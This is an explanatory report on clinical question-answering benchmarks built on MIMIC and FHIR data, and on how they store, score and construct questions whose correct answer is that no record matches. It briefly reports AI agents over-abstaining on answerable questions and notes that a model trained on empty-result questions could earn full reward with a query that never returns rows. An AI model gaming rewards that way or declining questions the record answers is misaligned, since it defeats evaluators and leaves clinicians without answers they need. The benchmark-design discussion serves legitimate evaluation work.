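# Clinical question-answering benchmarks when no record matches: empty answers and abstention

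## What it means for a patient record to hold no answer

Clinical question-answering benchmarks measure how well a computer program answers questions about a patient's medical record. Most of the questions have an answer in the record, such as a date, a dose or a count of visits. Others have none, for example because nobody ordered the test in question or because the patient had it at another hospital. The correct reply is then that the record holds no match. This reply is harder to score than it looks because several different situations lead to it.

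An electronic health record (EHR) is the stored data on a patient's care, including diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, vital signs and clinicians' notes. Hospitals usually keep the structured part in database tables. Each row of a laboratory table holds one result, with columns for the patient's number, the test, the time and the value. A program fetches rows with a query in SQL, the standard language for such databases. The query lists conditions (this patient, this test, after this date) and returns the rows that meet all of them. If no row does, the query still runs without error but returns an empty result, with no indication of why nothing matched.

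Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from the health-data body HL7, arranges the same data so that hospitals with different databases can exchange it. FHIR divides the data into small typed documents called resources, such as an Observation for a measurement, an Encounter for a visit, or an Immunization for a vaccination. Resources link to one another, and some make little sense alone. For example, a prescription may link to a separate Medication resource instead of naming the drug. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) report that the average patient's record in their data was about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), too long to give a model in one piece.

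The model therefore has to search the record. In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools to search the record, in one or more steps, before it answers. It might request every Observation with a certain code since a certain date, read what comes back, request something else, and write a few lines of Python to count the results. A benchmark supplies the records, the questions and an answer key, which stores the correct answers. Some benchmarks also list the records that support each answer.

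### The MIMIC data and FHIR-AgentBench

Patient records are confidential, so many benchmark builders work with MIMIC, a family of de-identified hospital databases. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation, which covers adults admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Version 2.2 holds 431,231 hospital stays. To protect identities, the curators removed names and similar identifiers and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. This preserves the intervals between events but changes the years, which is why benchmark questions refer to admissions in 2133.

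FHIR-AgentBench uses a small open subset of these data in FHIR form. Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science & Technology, the health-technology company Verily and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it from EHRSQL, an earlier benchmark whose questions came from more than 200 healthcare professionals. FHIR-AgentBench has 2,931 questions, each about a single patient. According to Verily's *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), they are based on about 100 patients and 80 question templates, so the questions vary more in their patients and values than in kind. One question is when a patient last had a phosphate test. The answer key gives the date and time, 2184-10-10 06:30, and the identifier of the one Observation that supports it.

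For about 24% of the questions, the answer key is empty, and Lee and colleagues kept these questions on purpose. A question's wording doesn't reveal whether its answer is empty, since the same question can have dozens of supporting resources for one patient and none for another. The best agent in their 2025 tests answered half of all the questions correctly. Verily later reported 80% for an agent it had tuned on the failures it saw in the benchmark.

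### One question, several kinds of "no data"

Suppose a clinician asks, "Was the patient given this vaccine at the last completed visit?" An agent might reply that there is no data in any of at least five situations, but that reply is right in only some of them.

| Situation | Right reply | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The database holds vaccinations, but none that matches this patient, vaccine and visit | "I found no record of this vaccine at that visit." | Empty-answer question |
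| An entry states that staff did not give the vaccine | "No. The record lists it as not given", with the reason if there is one | Refuted case |
| The database holds no vaccination data for anyone | "This database does not cover vaccinations, so I cannot answer from it." | Unanswerable question |
| "This vaccine" or "visit" has more than one plausible meaning | A question back to the clinician, or an answer that states the reading it uses | Ambiguous question |
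| A matching entry exists, but the search missed it or broke down | The answer in the entry, or failing that "My search did not complete." | Failed search |

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,486 question pairs on MIMIC-IV, divides empty answers into three cases by what is missing. In the first, there is no entry at all, such as when the patient has no recorded vaccination or no completed visit. In the second, the entry exists but a field that the question depends on is blank. This can easily happen with vaccinations, because HL7's *Resource Immunization* makes the link from a vaccination to a visit optional. The agent can compare dates instead, but the standard also accepts a date written as free text, which may be too vague to identify the visit. The honest reply is then that the patient had the vaccine but the record does not show when in relation to the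 visit. In the third, every entry is present and complete, but no combination of them meets the conditions, for instance because the patient had the dose one visit earlier. "Nothing at the last visit" is correct here, though a clinician would probably want to hear about the earlier dose as well.

In a refuted case, unlike all of these, the record contains evidence that the event did not happen. Every FHIR vaccination entry has a status of completed, entered-in-error or not-done, and can include a reason. HL7's *Immunization-example-refused* is a sample entry for a DTP vaccine (diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis) with the status not-done and the reason "medical precaution". An agent that checks only whether a DTP entry exists will wrongly answer that the patient received the vaccine. An agent that filters for completed vaccinations gets an empty result, and if it reports "no record found",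 it omits both the fact that the vaccine was recorded as not given and the reason, which the next clinician may need. Entries marked entered-in-error are mistakes, and an agent should ignore them.

The wording of the question also matters. If the clinician had asked what time the patient received the vaccine, the question would have assumed that the patient was vaccinated. Qiao and colleagues group stored values that contradict such an assumption with missing values, and they expect a null answer with the contradicting evidence attached.

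A question is unanswerable when the database does not cover its topic. Lee and colleagues give the example of what a patient's procedures cost this year, which cannot be answered for any patient because their data include no costs. They left such questions out of FHIR-AgentBench and suggested adding them later. Coverage is harder to judge for vaccines. HL7 acknowledges that some systems handle a vaccination like any other drug administration. Under the standard, these systems should also provide an Immunization resource, but a database may not follow it, so a search that finds no Immunization resources does not show that the database lacks vaccine data. An agent with access to only one patient's record also gets the same empty result whether the database does not cover vaccines or the patient is unvaccinated. Distinguishing the two requires documentation of what the database covers or a look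 at other patients' records.

Whether a record holds an answer can depend on how an ambiguous question is read. "Visit" may mean a hospital admission or any contact with a clinic, so a question about a vaccine given at the last visit may have an answer under only one of these meanings. In FHIR data, an inpatient stay can also be nested inside another Encounter, and Lee and colleagues saw agents count every Encounter when the question meant only inpatient stays. Benchmark builders can remove much of this ambiguity by adding context to the question. FHIR-AgentBench does this when a term such as "SpO2" stands for a particular item name in the database.

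A failed search makes a score hard to judge because its reply can match a correct report of absence word for word. The error lies in an earlier step, such as a query that used the wrong code.

Whether a correct report of absence counts as an answer or a refusal is partly a matter of convention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum from "I don't know" to expressions of doubt. Its grounds for abstaining include ambiguous requests and insufficient context. But "no record of this vaccine at that visit" is also a finding that the agent had to search for. FHIR-AgentBench scores it as an answer, whatever form it takes in the answer key, such as an empty list or a zero. Qiao and colleagues call it abstention, but the agent passes only if its tool calls establish which condition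 the record fails to meet, so a bare refusal gets no credit. In the broad sense of declining to give the requested answer, with or without a reason, abstention covers both refusals and reports of absence.

### Why a missing entry rarely proves that nothing happened

"No record of the vaccine" and "the patient did not have the vaccine" are different claims. Inferring the second from the first relies on what database theory calls the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasted this with the open-world assumption, under which the only answers are those that follow from the stored facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement also counts as false if nothing in the database implies that it is true. This is sensible for a payroll that lists every employee, since somebody who is not on the list does not work there. But the assumption is only reliable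 when the data are complete, and patient records seldom are.

One reason a record may hold no answer is that the patient received care elsewhere. Vaccines are a good example because so many people get them outside their usual practice. *Seasonal influenza vaccination delivery through community pharmacists in England* compared the doses that London pharmacies logged in 2014/15 with the doses that family doctors' systems reported as given outside the practice. At most 75% of the pharmacy doses reached the doctors' data, so a search of the doctor's record would have come back empty for at least a quarter of them. *Identifying vaccination rates of adult patients in ambulatory care clinics* describes three clinics in rural Virginia whose medical records did not update automatically from the state's vaccination registry. At one of the three, nurses routinely looked patients up in the registry at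 each appointment. Even when a dose given elsewhere is recorded, the entry can be incomplete. *Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases* reports that patient-reported vaccinations often lacked the manufacturer, the lot number and the injection site.

The other reason a record may hold no answer is that staff never made the entry, or made it somewhere outside the data set. Such gaps can be common. Dameron, Besana and colleagues (2013), in *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information*, examined 286 prostate cancer cases that specialists in Rennes discussed over about six months. The hospital form for these cases had 65 fields, each of which clinicians could mark as "not specified". On average, 39.6 fields (61%) had no known value, and even the most complete case lacked 22.

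Dameron and colleagues also studied how the closed-world assumption affects the use of such data in recruiting for clinical trials, where a patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. If a trial excludes people with diabetes and a patient's form doesn't mention diabetes, a program cannot prove that the patient is free of it, so it rejects the patient. In a worked example with nine combinations of true, false and unknown, this logic accepts one patient and rejects eight. Five of the rejections are correct, but the other three patients might well be eligible, and a doctor should look at them. The four real trials in the study had 30, 23, 6 and 2 eligible patients, although no patient had all the relevant fields filled in.

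MIMIC has such gaps by design. Most of its data come from a single hospital, and frequent vital signs are available only for the time a patient spends in intensive care. A missing blood pressure from a general ward therefore gives almost no indication of whether a nurse measured it. In a few places, the curators state what a gap means. Johnson and colleagues explain that a blank date of death means the patient was alive for at least a year after the last discharge, and supports no further inference. They could say this because they had linked the patients to the Massachusetts death registry, though it might miss deaths in other states.

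The closed-world assumption is more defensible for some kinds of data. In *Matching Patient Records to Clinical Trials Using Ontologies*, Patel, Cimino and colleagues (2007) matched a year of records from Columbia University Medical Center, covering some 240,000 patients, against trial criteria. They concluded that laboratory and radiology data need open-world reasoning, since the lack of a positive test result is no evidence of a negative one. For pharmacy data, they accepted the closed-world assumption that a patient with no entry for a drug is not taking it. That seems reasonable for drugs that a hospital gives to its own inpatients, but much weaker for anything a patient can get at a local shop, including vaccines, which some databases file among the drugs.

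In FHIR, when a list such as a patient's allergies is empty, a clinician can attach a coded reason from HL7's *List Empty Reasons*. The code "nil known" means that somebody investigated and there is nothing to list, and it is defined as "not a default position asserted by a computer system". Other codes mean that nobody asked, that the information was withheld for privacy, or that staff could not obtain it, for instance because the patient was unconscious. An empty allergy list supports the answer "no known allergies" if it is coded "nil known", but without a coded reason it supports only "no allergies recorded".

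A benchmark builder can verify the answer "no record of X" by querying the database, but cannot verify "X did not happen" this way unless somebody recorded the negative or the data are known to be complete on that point. An agent that replies "the patient never had this vaccine" on the basis of an empty result is therefore making an unsupported claim, even if the answer key marks it correct.

### Two ways to mislead a clinician

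When the record holds no match, the obvious danger is a fabricated answer, a specific answer that no record supports. Such an answer can still contain real data. Qiao and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the first insulin dose after a patient's blood potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The faulty reply is 10 units at 09:00. That dose is in the record, but the high potassium result came at 10:00, and the record shows no insulin after it. Insulin is a standard emergency treatment for high potassium, so a doctor who trusted the reply could believe that a colleague had already dealt with a dangerous result. The example does not measure how often such replies cause harm.

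The opposite error is a false absence report, in which the system replies that no records match when some do. In tests by Lee and colleagues, one agent reported 0 ostomy output entries since a certain date when the record held 68. A zero doesn't look suspicious, so a clinician has little reason to check it.

Whether it is worse to fabricate an answer or to miss one depends on the question. A fabricated vaccination can leave a patient unprotected, while a missed one may only lead to an unnecessary dose. The reverse is true of drug allergies, since a missed penicillin allergy can kill, while an invented one mostly narrows the choice of antibiotics. An agent can also fabricate fewer answers by declining more questions, but Qiao and colleagues warn that this may look like caution without making the agent more reliable. Declining questions that the record does answer, known as over-abstention,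 leaves the clinician to search the record by hand.

### Benchmarks that took an answer for granted

Many question-answering benchmarks could not detect any of this, because every question in them had an answer. SQuAD 2.0, which Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2018, was the turning point for general question answering. The original SQuAD contained questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer was always a phrase or passage from the paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the most likely one. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that resembled the old ones but had no answer in the paragraph, and a system had to recognise them and abstain.

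Clinical benchmarks have each covered a different part of the problem. EHRSQL, in 2022, included questions that do not fit its database's structure or that need outside knowledge, which this report calls unanswerable. Three years later, Lee and colleagues still described a non-empty answer as a common benchmark assumption. FHIR-AgentBench challenges that assumption with empty-answer questions but leaves out unanswerable ones. EHR-RobustGym includes only requests that its database could in principle satisfy, and pairs each unsupported question with a supported one. A good result on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of how an agent would do on the others, since an agent may recognize that a database has no cost data and still invent a dose that is missing from a patient's record. All three also differ from SQuAD 2.0, where a system receives the whole paragraph. An agent working on a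 patient record sees only what its own queries return, and has to judge from that whether the rest of the record also lacks an answer.

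## Writing the empty answer into the answer key

Benchmark builders usually produce an answer key by running a query for each question and saving the output. The output is a date, a name or a number if the record holds a match, but otherwise it depends on how the builder wrote the query. An answer key can therefore contain several values that all mean "no matching record", and a scoring program that compares replies to the key literally will mark correct replies wrong.

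### What SQL returns when nothing matches

The laboratory table below has five rows. NULL is SQL's marker for a missing value, so patient 102 has a phosphate test on file but no result.

| Row | patient | test | taken | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | potassium | 2133-03-02 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 101 | potassium | 2133-03-04 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 101 | sodium | 2133-03-04 | 139 |
| 4 | 102 | potassium | 2133-05-11 | 3.8 |
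| 5 | 102 | phosphate | 2133-05-11 | NULL |

Patient 101 has no phosphate test at all. Four simple questions about it give these outputs:

```sql
-- What was the phosphate value?
SELECT value FROM labs
WHERE patient = 101 AND test = 'phosphate';
-- Output: no rows

-- What was the highest phosphate value?
SELECT MAX(value) FROM labs
WHERE patient = 101 AND test = 'phosphate';
-- Output: one row containing NULL

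-- How many phosphate tests did the patient have?
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM labs
WHERE patient = 101 AND test = 'phosphate';
-- Output: one row containing 0

-- Did the patient have any phosphate test?
SELECT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM labs
WHERE patient = 101 AND test = 'phosphate');
-- Output: one row containing 0 or false, depending on the database system
```

The first query selects rows, and none meet the conditions, so its result is empty. Functions such as MAX, AVG (the average) and SUM condense any number of rows into one. When no rows match, they still return one row, which contains NULL. The total insulin dose of a patient who had no insulin is therefore NULL, where a clinician would expect 0 units.

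This is hard to manage because most questions have more than one sensible query. To find the date of patient 101's last phosphate test, one programmer might sort the matching rows by date and take the latest, which returns no rows. Another might ask for `MAX(taken)`, which returns NULL. Both queries are correct, yet their outputs differ. A simple count returns 0 when nothing matches, but adding `GROUP BY patient` to get one count per patient makes the query return no rows.

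*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which systems translated questions into SQL. A translation counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. In the main ranking, one wrong query cancelled out ten correct ones. When no record matches, `MAX(taken)` returns NULL, while a query that sorts the rows returns no rows. Unless the scoring program treats these results as equal, a system that used `MAX(taken)` where the reference query sorted the rows would receive the ten-answer penalty despite correctly finding no match.

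Literal comparison can also give a system credit it has not earned. A program that misspells the test as "phosphat" gets no rows for any patient, which matches an empty key. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) lists seven faulty queries in FHIRPath, a query language for FHIR data. Four found nothing although the record held an answer. Two of these returned 0, one an empty list and one an empty string. The comparison exposed these failures because the answer key held a real value each time, but some would have passed against an empty key.

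Treating all empty outputs as one value would accept some wrong answers, so the scorer has to account for the type of answer the question calls for. For "How many phosphate tests?", 0 and "none on record" mean the same thing, but for "What was the highest phosphate value?", 0 is a fabricated answer. The comparison code also has to handle missing values explicitly, because `NULL = NULL` is not true in SQL, and NaN, which data-analysis software often substitutes for a missing number, does not equal itself.

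### One NULL, three kinds of absence

A builder can often find out why an output is empty by counting the rows at each stage of the search. Suppose a question asks for a patient's highest result above 6.0. `MAX(value)` returns NULL in all three cases below, but the row counts differ.

| Question | Rows for this patient and test | Rows with a value | Rows above 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 101's phosphate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
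| Patient 102's phosphate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 102's potassium | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows show, in order, the three cases from EHR-RobustGym, which Qiao and colleagues call the record, value and query levels. A question belongs to the value level only if every record that could answer it has the same gap. On a simple table like this one, a builder can work out the level automatically with a single extra query:

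```sql
SELECT COUNT(*),
       COUNT(value),
       COUNT(CASE WHEN value > 6.0 THEN 1 END)
FROM labs
WHERE patient = 102 AND test = 'phosphate';
-- Output: 1, 0, 0
```

This works because `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(value)` skips rows where `value` is NULL. Questions that link several tables need one such count for each link.

### What a FHIR server returns

A FHIR server responds to a search with a Bundle, a resource that wraps a list of other resources. In the specification for release 4, the version that FHIR-AgentBench uses, HL7 writes that "An empty search result is not a failure". The server reports success, and error codes are for searches that it refused or could not run. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes* likewise requires 200, the code for success, when a proper search has nothing to return. But in a developers' forum thread, *search results in empty set*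 (2017), one participant reported that some servers sent 200 and others 404, the web's code for "not found". An agent's search tool may treat a 404 as a breakdown, so a builder should check what the benchmark's own server sends.

A successful empty result is still weak evidence that the patient has no such record. HL7 recommends that servers also return an empty result when the patient number does not exist, the server does not know the code, or the date lies outside the period the system covers. The server may add a warning, as in HL7's sample response *Bundle-search-warning.json*, which has a total of 0 but lists one entry, a message that no patient has the number 123456. A program that counts the entries instead of reading the total will find one result. If there is no warning, the list may be missing altogether. Sarul (2016), in *returning search bundle with no result*, asked whether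 the list should be present but empty, and learned that FHIR does not permit empty lists.

A message inside an empty Bundle can also mean that the sender is withholding data. In HL7's *How does this profile describes that the search didn't return any matches?*, a discussion of rules for exchanging clinical data, the working group distinguished this case from "no records found". A benchmark builder who saves only the number of results would lose this distinction.

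The search that the server ran may also differ from the one the builder wrote. By default, release 4 servers should ignore filters that they do not support. If a server ignores a date filter, it returns results from all dates, and a question that should have an empty answer seems to have matching records. Conversely, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, warn that one malformed search parameter can silently return empty results, although HL7 recommends an error message for incorrect syntax. HL7 requires servers to include in the Bundle a link with the search parameters that they actually used. As a partial safeguard, builders can save this link with the answer and compare it with the question.

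Sometimes a search finds a resource that has no value. An Observation can carry a field called dataAbsentReason, which gives a coded reason for the missing result. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on synthetic patient charts, gives an example in which a hemoglobin test has the status "final", no value, and the reason "unknown". A search for hemoglobin tests would return this resource, so the total is 1 even though there is no value to report. The correct reply is that the chart lists the test without a usable result.

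Allergies pose the opposite problem, because a resource can report an absence. Clinicians can record "no known allergies" as an AllergyIntolerance resource with a code for that meaning. A search for the patient's allergies then returns one resource, and an answer key built by counting resources would show one allergy. If nobody has entered anything about allergies, the search returns an empty Bundle with a success code, as other developers told Suresh (2021, *Absence of Patient Record*). As with coded and uncoded empty lists, only the coded entry supports the answer "no known allergies".

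### How six benchmarks store the case

| Benchmark | What the key holds when nothing matches | What it loses or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR-AgentBench | The SQL output (empty, zero or "no") and an empty list of supporting resources | Why nothing matched, and where an agent has to look |
| EHR-RobustGym | NULL and the requirement that the record fails to meet | Its value level mixes missing values with values that contradict the question |
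| PatientFlowSynth | The label `insufficient_evidence`, the relevant records and the required searches | The label alone covers both a missing entry and an entry without a usable value |
| EHRSQL 2024 | A reference query and its result; abstention is correct only for unanswerable questions | Why nothing matched |
| MedAgentBench | −1 for a missing measurement | Why it is missing; −1 can also be a real value |
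| FHIRPath-QA | No convention, since the builders generated questions that have answers | The whole case |

FHIR-AgentBench keeps answers in the format SQL returned, so `[[1]]` means "yes". A zero, meaning "no", is ambiguous. "Was the last potassium result higher than the first?" and "Did the patient have any phosphate test?" can both have the answer "no", but the first "no" is based on two Observations and the second on none. The list of supporting resources distinguishes the two cases. Lee and colleagues state that non-empty answers always have supporting resources and empty answers never do, so they presumably class a zero without supporting resources as empty.

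An empty list nevertheless describes the evidence for an absence poorly. To establish that a patient had no vaccine at the last visit, an agent must first find that visit. PatientFlowSynth records such evidence in its answer key. In the hemoglobin example, the key lists the visit and the Observation without a value as necessary evidence, and it specifies a search for hemoglobin results restricted to the right visit and date.

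PatientFlowSynth also defines its `insufficient_evidence` label exactly. The benchmark's rules sort the matching records into those that support a claim and those that refute it, and the label applies if both groups are empty. A vaccination with the status "not-done" counts as refuting evidence, so it is labelled differently from a vaccination with no record. But a record that neither supports nor refutes the claim, such as a test without a value, gets the same label as no record at all. One clinician who checked 20 cases agreed with 19 of the labels but raised concerns about 11 cases, including all five with insufficient evidence. Mostly, the clinician asked for values or events to be displayed more clearly, to distinguish absence, refutation and conflict. One reviewer's opinion is limited evidence, but it suggests that a single label for missing evidence is too coarse for clinical readers.

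"Abstention" has nearly opposite meanings in EHRSQL 2024 and EHR-RobustGym. In EHRSQL 2024, a question that the database covers counts as answerable even if its query returns nothing. A system must submit the query and gets no credit for abstaining. In EHR-RobustGym, abstaining with evidence is the correct response to such a question. Merging the two data sets without converting the answer keys would reward opposite behavior on the same kind of question.

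MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated FHIR record system, uses −1 to mean that no record matches. A program can check this answer easily, but −1 can also be a real laboratory value, such as a normal base excess of −1 mmol/L in a blood gas test. The code also doesn't specify what the agent should do when a result is missing. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues discuss a task that asks for a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and tells the agent to order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The task doesn't say what to do if there is no result, and their agent sometimes ordered a test and sometimes did not. The scoring program required both −1 and a new order, a rule the agent could learn only from feedback on its failures. Such failures are caused by the task's wording, so counting them as agent errors makes the score misleading.

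### What a key entry should hold

The best features of these formats are compatible. A key can combine EHR-RobustGym's unmet requirement with PatientFlowSynth's relevant records and required searches, and keep the expected type of answer next to them. For patient 102's phosphate value in the table above, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "question": "What was patient 102's last phosphate value?",
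  "answer_type": "number",
  "answer": null,
  "absence": "value_missing",
  "unmet_requirement": "the phosphate test has no result",
  "scope": {
    "table": "labs",
    "patient": 102,
    "test": "phosphate",
    "period": "all dates"
  },
  "relevant_rows": [5],
  "accept": ["A phosphate test is on file, but without a result."],
  "reject": ["0", "The patient never had a phosphate test."]
}
```

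The `absence` field should at least separate a missing record, a missing value, an unmet condition, a refuted event and a topic that the database does not cover. Builders can then report results for each kind. Separating them adds little work because the counts that determine the first three are quick to run. The answer for a refuted event should be "no" with the supporting entry beside it, not null.

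The scope should list the conditions on the patient, code, period and visit instead of prescribing one exact query, because different queries can cover the same records. When Cuturrufo and colleagues rescored their earlier tests to accept searches they had verified as equivalent, 1,301 failures became successes. The agent must also be able to retrieve every record in the scope. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, each of the agent's searches returned at most 200 items, while the program that checked the answers could fetch up to 5,000, so an agent could miss a record that the program retrieved. Builders should use the same limit for both, or let the agent request more pages of results.

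The accepted wordings matter most for counts and yes/no questions. FHIR-AgentBench instructs its agents to state clearly when they cannot find the relevant data. An agent following this instruction may reply "I could not find any phosphate tests" where the key holds 0. The key should specify whether that reply is correct before anyone runs an agent, regardless of how replies are then matched to it. For a count, it seems reasonable to accept both "0" and "none on record" but to reject "I could not complete the search". For a highest value or a last date, no number or date should be accepted, including 0 and −1, unless the agent's instructions define that number as the code for a missing value.

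## Building questions whose correct answer is that nothing matches

A builder who fills question templates with random patients, drugs and dates will get some questions that no record answers. Many builders throw these away. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,742 questions in a poll of staff at a Korean university hospital, turned them into templates, and filled these with values from the database. They then checked that every query returned at least one valid answer. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) explains that a model could earn full reward on training questions with empty results by writing `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, a query that never returns a row. The builders therefore rewrote the conditions until every question had an answer.

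That makes sense for training data made only of separate questions, but a test needs some questions whose correct answer is empty. A builder can get them in three ways.

| Method | Example | What stays fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun existing questions and keep the empty results | FHIR-AgentBench | The patients' data | The result may be empty because the query is faulty |
| Change one condition in the question | EHR-RobustGym | The database | The changed condition may hint at the answer |
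| Change the chart | PatientFlowSynth | The question and the search program | The edited chart may be unlike a real one |

### Keeping the questions that come back empty

FHIR-AgentBench took its questions and SQL queries from the EHRSQL 2024 competition, whose organizers had simplified the MIMIC-IV data by putting all values in lower case and moving the dates to a fixed year. FHIR-AgentBench uses the original data, where the old queries could have returned nothing for trivial reasons. A case-sensitive search for "lorazepam" finds nothing if the hospital wrote "LORazepam", and a search for October 2100 finds nothing if the patient's dates are all in 2133.

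Lee and colleagues therefore restored the questions. If a question contained a full date, they replaced the year with the one MIMIC-IV assigns to the patient's admission. If it contained a relative expression such as "today", they added a sentence such as "Assume the current time is 2133-12-31 23:59:00." They also mapped each lower-case term back to the spellings in the original data. Then they reran the SQL, which produced the benchmark's empty answers, about 24% of the total.

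Lee and colleagues had already left out unanswerable questions and questions about groups of patients, which take too long to answer through a FHIR server. The share of questions with no supporting resources is similar in a part of the benchmark that Knorr and colleagues used for validation, at 110 of 424 (26%).

It is less clear why there are so many empty answers. The original EHRSQL check would have caught all of these questions. If the competition's organizers applied the same check, the empty answers appeared only during the conversion, and some may be side effects of it. For example, a restored query might search for one spelling of a drug when the patient's record uses another. Lee and colleagues describe the empty answers as correct, and they repeatedly reviewed whether questions and answers matched, but they report no separate error rate for the empty ones. The lists of supporting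 resources are not an independent check, because they come from modified versions of the same SQL queries, and a fault in a query's conditions would empty both the answer and the list.

The great advantage of this method is realism, because the questions originated with hospital staff, the patients are real, and nobody designed the gaps. But the builders have no control over why an answer is empty. The 24% also depends on which values they put into the templates, so it doesn't estimate how often clinicians ask about something that is not in the record.

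### Changing one condition in the question

In EHR-RobustGym, Qiao and colleagues deliberately create empty answers by pairing each question that has an answer ("Clean") with a similar question that has none ("Noise"). Both questions run against the same unaltered database, so "Noise" does not mean that the data is noisier.

Qiao and colleagues turned EHRSQL templates and questions that clinicians ask when they review charts into 51 programs, each of which generates requests together with their SQL. They kept a Clean question if its query ran and returned a suitable answer. The program then changed exactly one necessary condition to produce the Noise question. They kept the pair only if both queries ran and only the Clean question had an answer. A language model then rewrote the two questions together in more natural English. The dataset has 4,478 pairs for training and 1,008 for testing.

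The record, value and query levels introduced earlier have formal definitions. *D* is the database and *q* is the question.

| Level | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Record | D[u] = ∅ | The database has no record of *u*, a patient, visit or event that the question requires |
| Value | v = NULL, or v ≠ v_q, for every candidate record | The record exists, but the required field *v* is blank or contradicts the value *v_q* that the question assumes |
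| Query | C_q(D) ≠ ∅, but φ_q(C) = 0 for every C in C_q(D) | The records and values exist, but no combination of them meets the conditions |

C_q(D) is the set of record combinations that pass the record and value requirements. The function φ_q(C) equals 1 if a combination C also meets the question's other conditions, such as thresholds, the order of events and links to a visit, and 0 otherwise.

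The earlier question about the first insulin dose after a potassium result above 6.0 mmol/L is a query-level case. The record lists 10 units of insulin at 09:00, but the first such potassium result came at 10:00. Both entries are complete, so C_q(D) contains the combination (potassium at 10:00, insulin at 09:00). But φ_q requires the insulin to come after the potassium result, so it equals 0 here. There is no later insulin dose, so the answer is NULL. This would be a record-level case if the patient had no insulin entry, and a value-level case if the only insulin entry was at 11:00 and its dose was blank.

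Suppose the same patient also had a potassium result of 5.4 at 08:00, and the paired question lowers the threshold from 6.0 to 5.0. The 08:00 result is then the first to qualify. The insulin at 09:00 comes after it, so φ_q equals 1 and the answer is 10 units. Getting both questions right requires checking the order of events. An agent that always reports the dose or always replies NULL will get one wrong, so the pair removes the shortcut that makes empty results dangerous in training.

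Qiao and colleagues publish three full pairs, shortened here:

| Level | Clean question and answer | Noise question | Why the answer is NULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | When did the procedure list first include a certain heart test? 2117-04-07 | When did it include the test for the second time? | The test appears only once |
| Value | The first insulin entry was marked as administered. What was the dose? 2 units | The second insulin entry was marked as administered. What was the dose? | The second entry states that staff did not give the dose |
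| Query | The second hospital stay included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. What was the earliest potassium result? 4.3 mEq/L | The first hospital stay included this diagnosis. What was the earliest potassium result? | The first stay has no such diagnosis |

All three pairs differ by swapping "first" and "second" but belong to different levels. The level depends on what the record does not support, so a builder cannot assign it from the wording alone.

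Some Noise questions have matching records, but too few to report. Half of the test pairs concern groups of patients, and the agent's instructions forbid reporting a statistic when fewer than five patients, stays or other units qualify. In 260 of the 1,008 Noise questions in the test set, between one and four units qualify, so the correct reply is NULL. The 504 pairs about single patients, examined separately, therefore give a clearer picture of how an agent handles missing data.

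### Changing the chart

PatientFlowSynth keeps the question fixed and edits the patient's chart. Cuturrufo and colleagues used 225 artificial patients from Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories. For each task, their software chooses a chart and a search program, runs the program on the chart, and writes the question from the program. The part that writes the question has no access to the chart or the correct label, so it cannot reveal them. The software then makes variants of the chart by changing fields or inserting records, and reruns the same program after each change to get the new label.

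If *S* is the set of matching records that support the claim and *N* the set that refute it, a function g(S, N) gives one of four evidence states. For the claim that a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit, it works as follows:

| S | N | g(S, N) | What the chart holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not empty | Empty | Supported | A vaccination with the status "completed" |
| Empty | Not empty | Refuted | A vaccination with the status "not-done" |
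| Not empty | Not empty | Conflicting evidence | Both entries |
| Empty | Empty | Insufficient evidence | No entry that counts either way |

A matched family is a set of charts that covers all four states for the same patient, question and program. If an agent gets the supported chart right and the insufficient one wrong, neither the patient nor the question's wording can explain the difference.

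Two entries conflict only if they share an identifier that marks them as versions of the same event. If a patient refused a vaccine and staff recorded a later dose as a separate event, the claim that the patient was vaccinated counts as supported, because support outranks refutation. Some questions combine two claims, such as a hemoglobin result and a flu vaccination. The combination is supported only if both claims have supporting evidence, but refuting evidence for either one is enough to refute it. So if the hemoglobin result is missing, the combination has insufficient evidence when the vaccination is completed and is refuted when it is marked "not-done".

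Cuturrufo and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are policies of the benchmark, not facts of medicine. One rule, for example, treats a canceled laboratory test as refuting a claim that a result exists. Two clinicians who reviewed ten scenarios disagreed on whether a vaccination record marked completed conflicts with one marked not done. A builder who adopts such rules should publish them with the answer key, because an agent that follows a different but reasonable rule will otherwise lose points.

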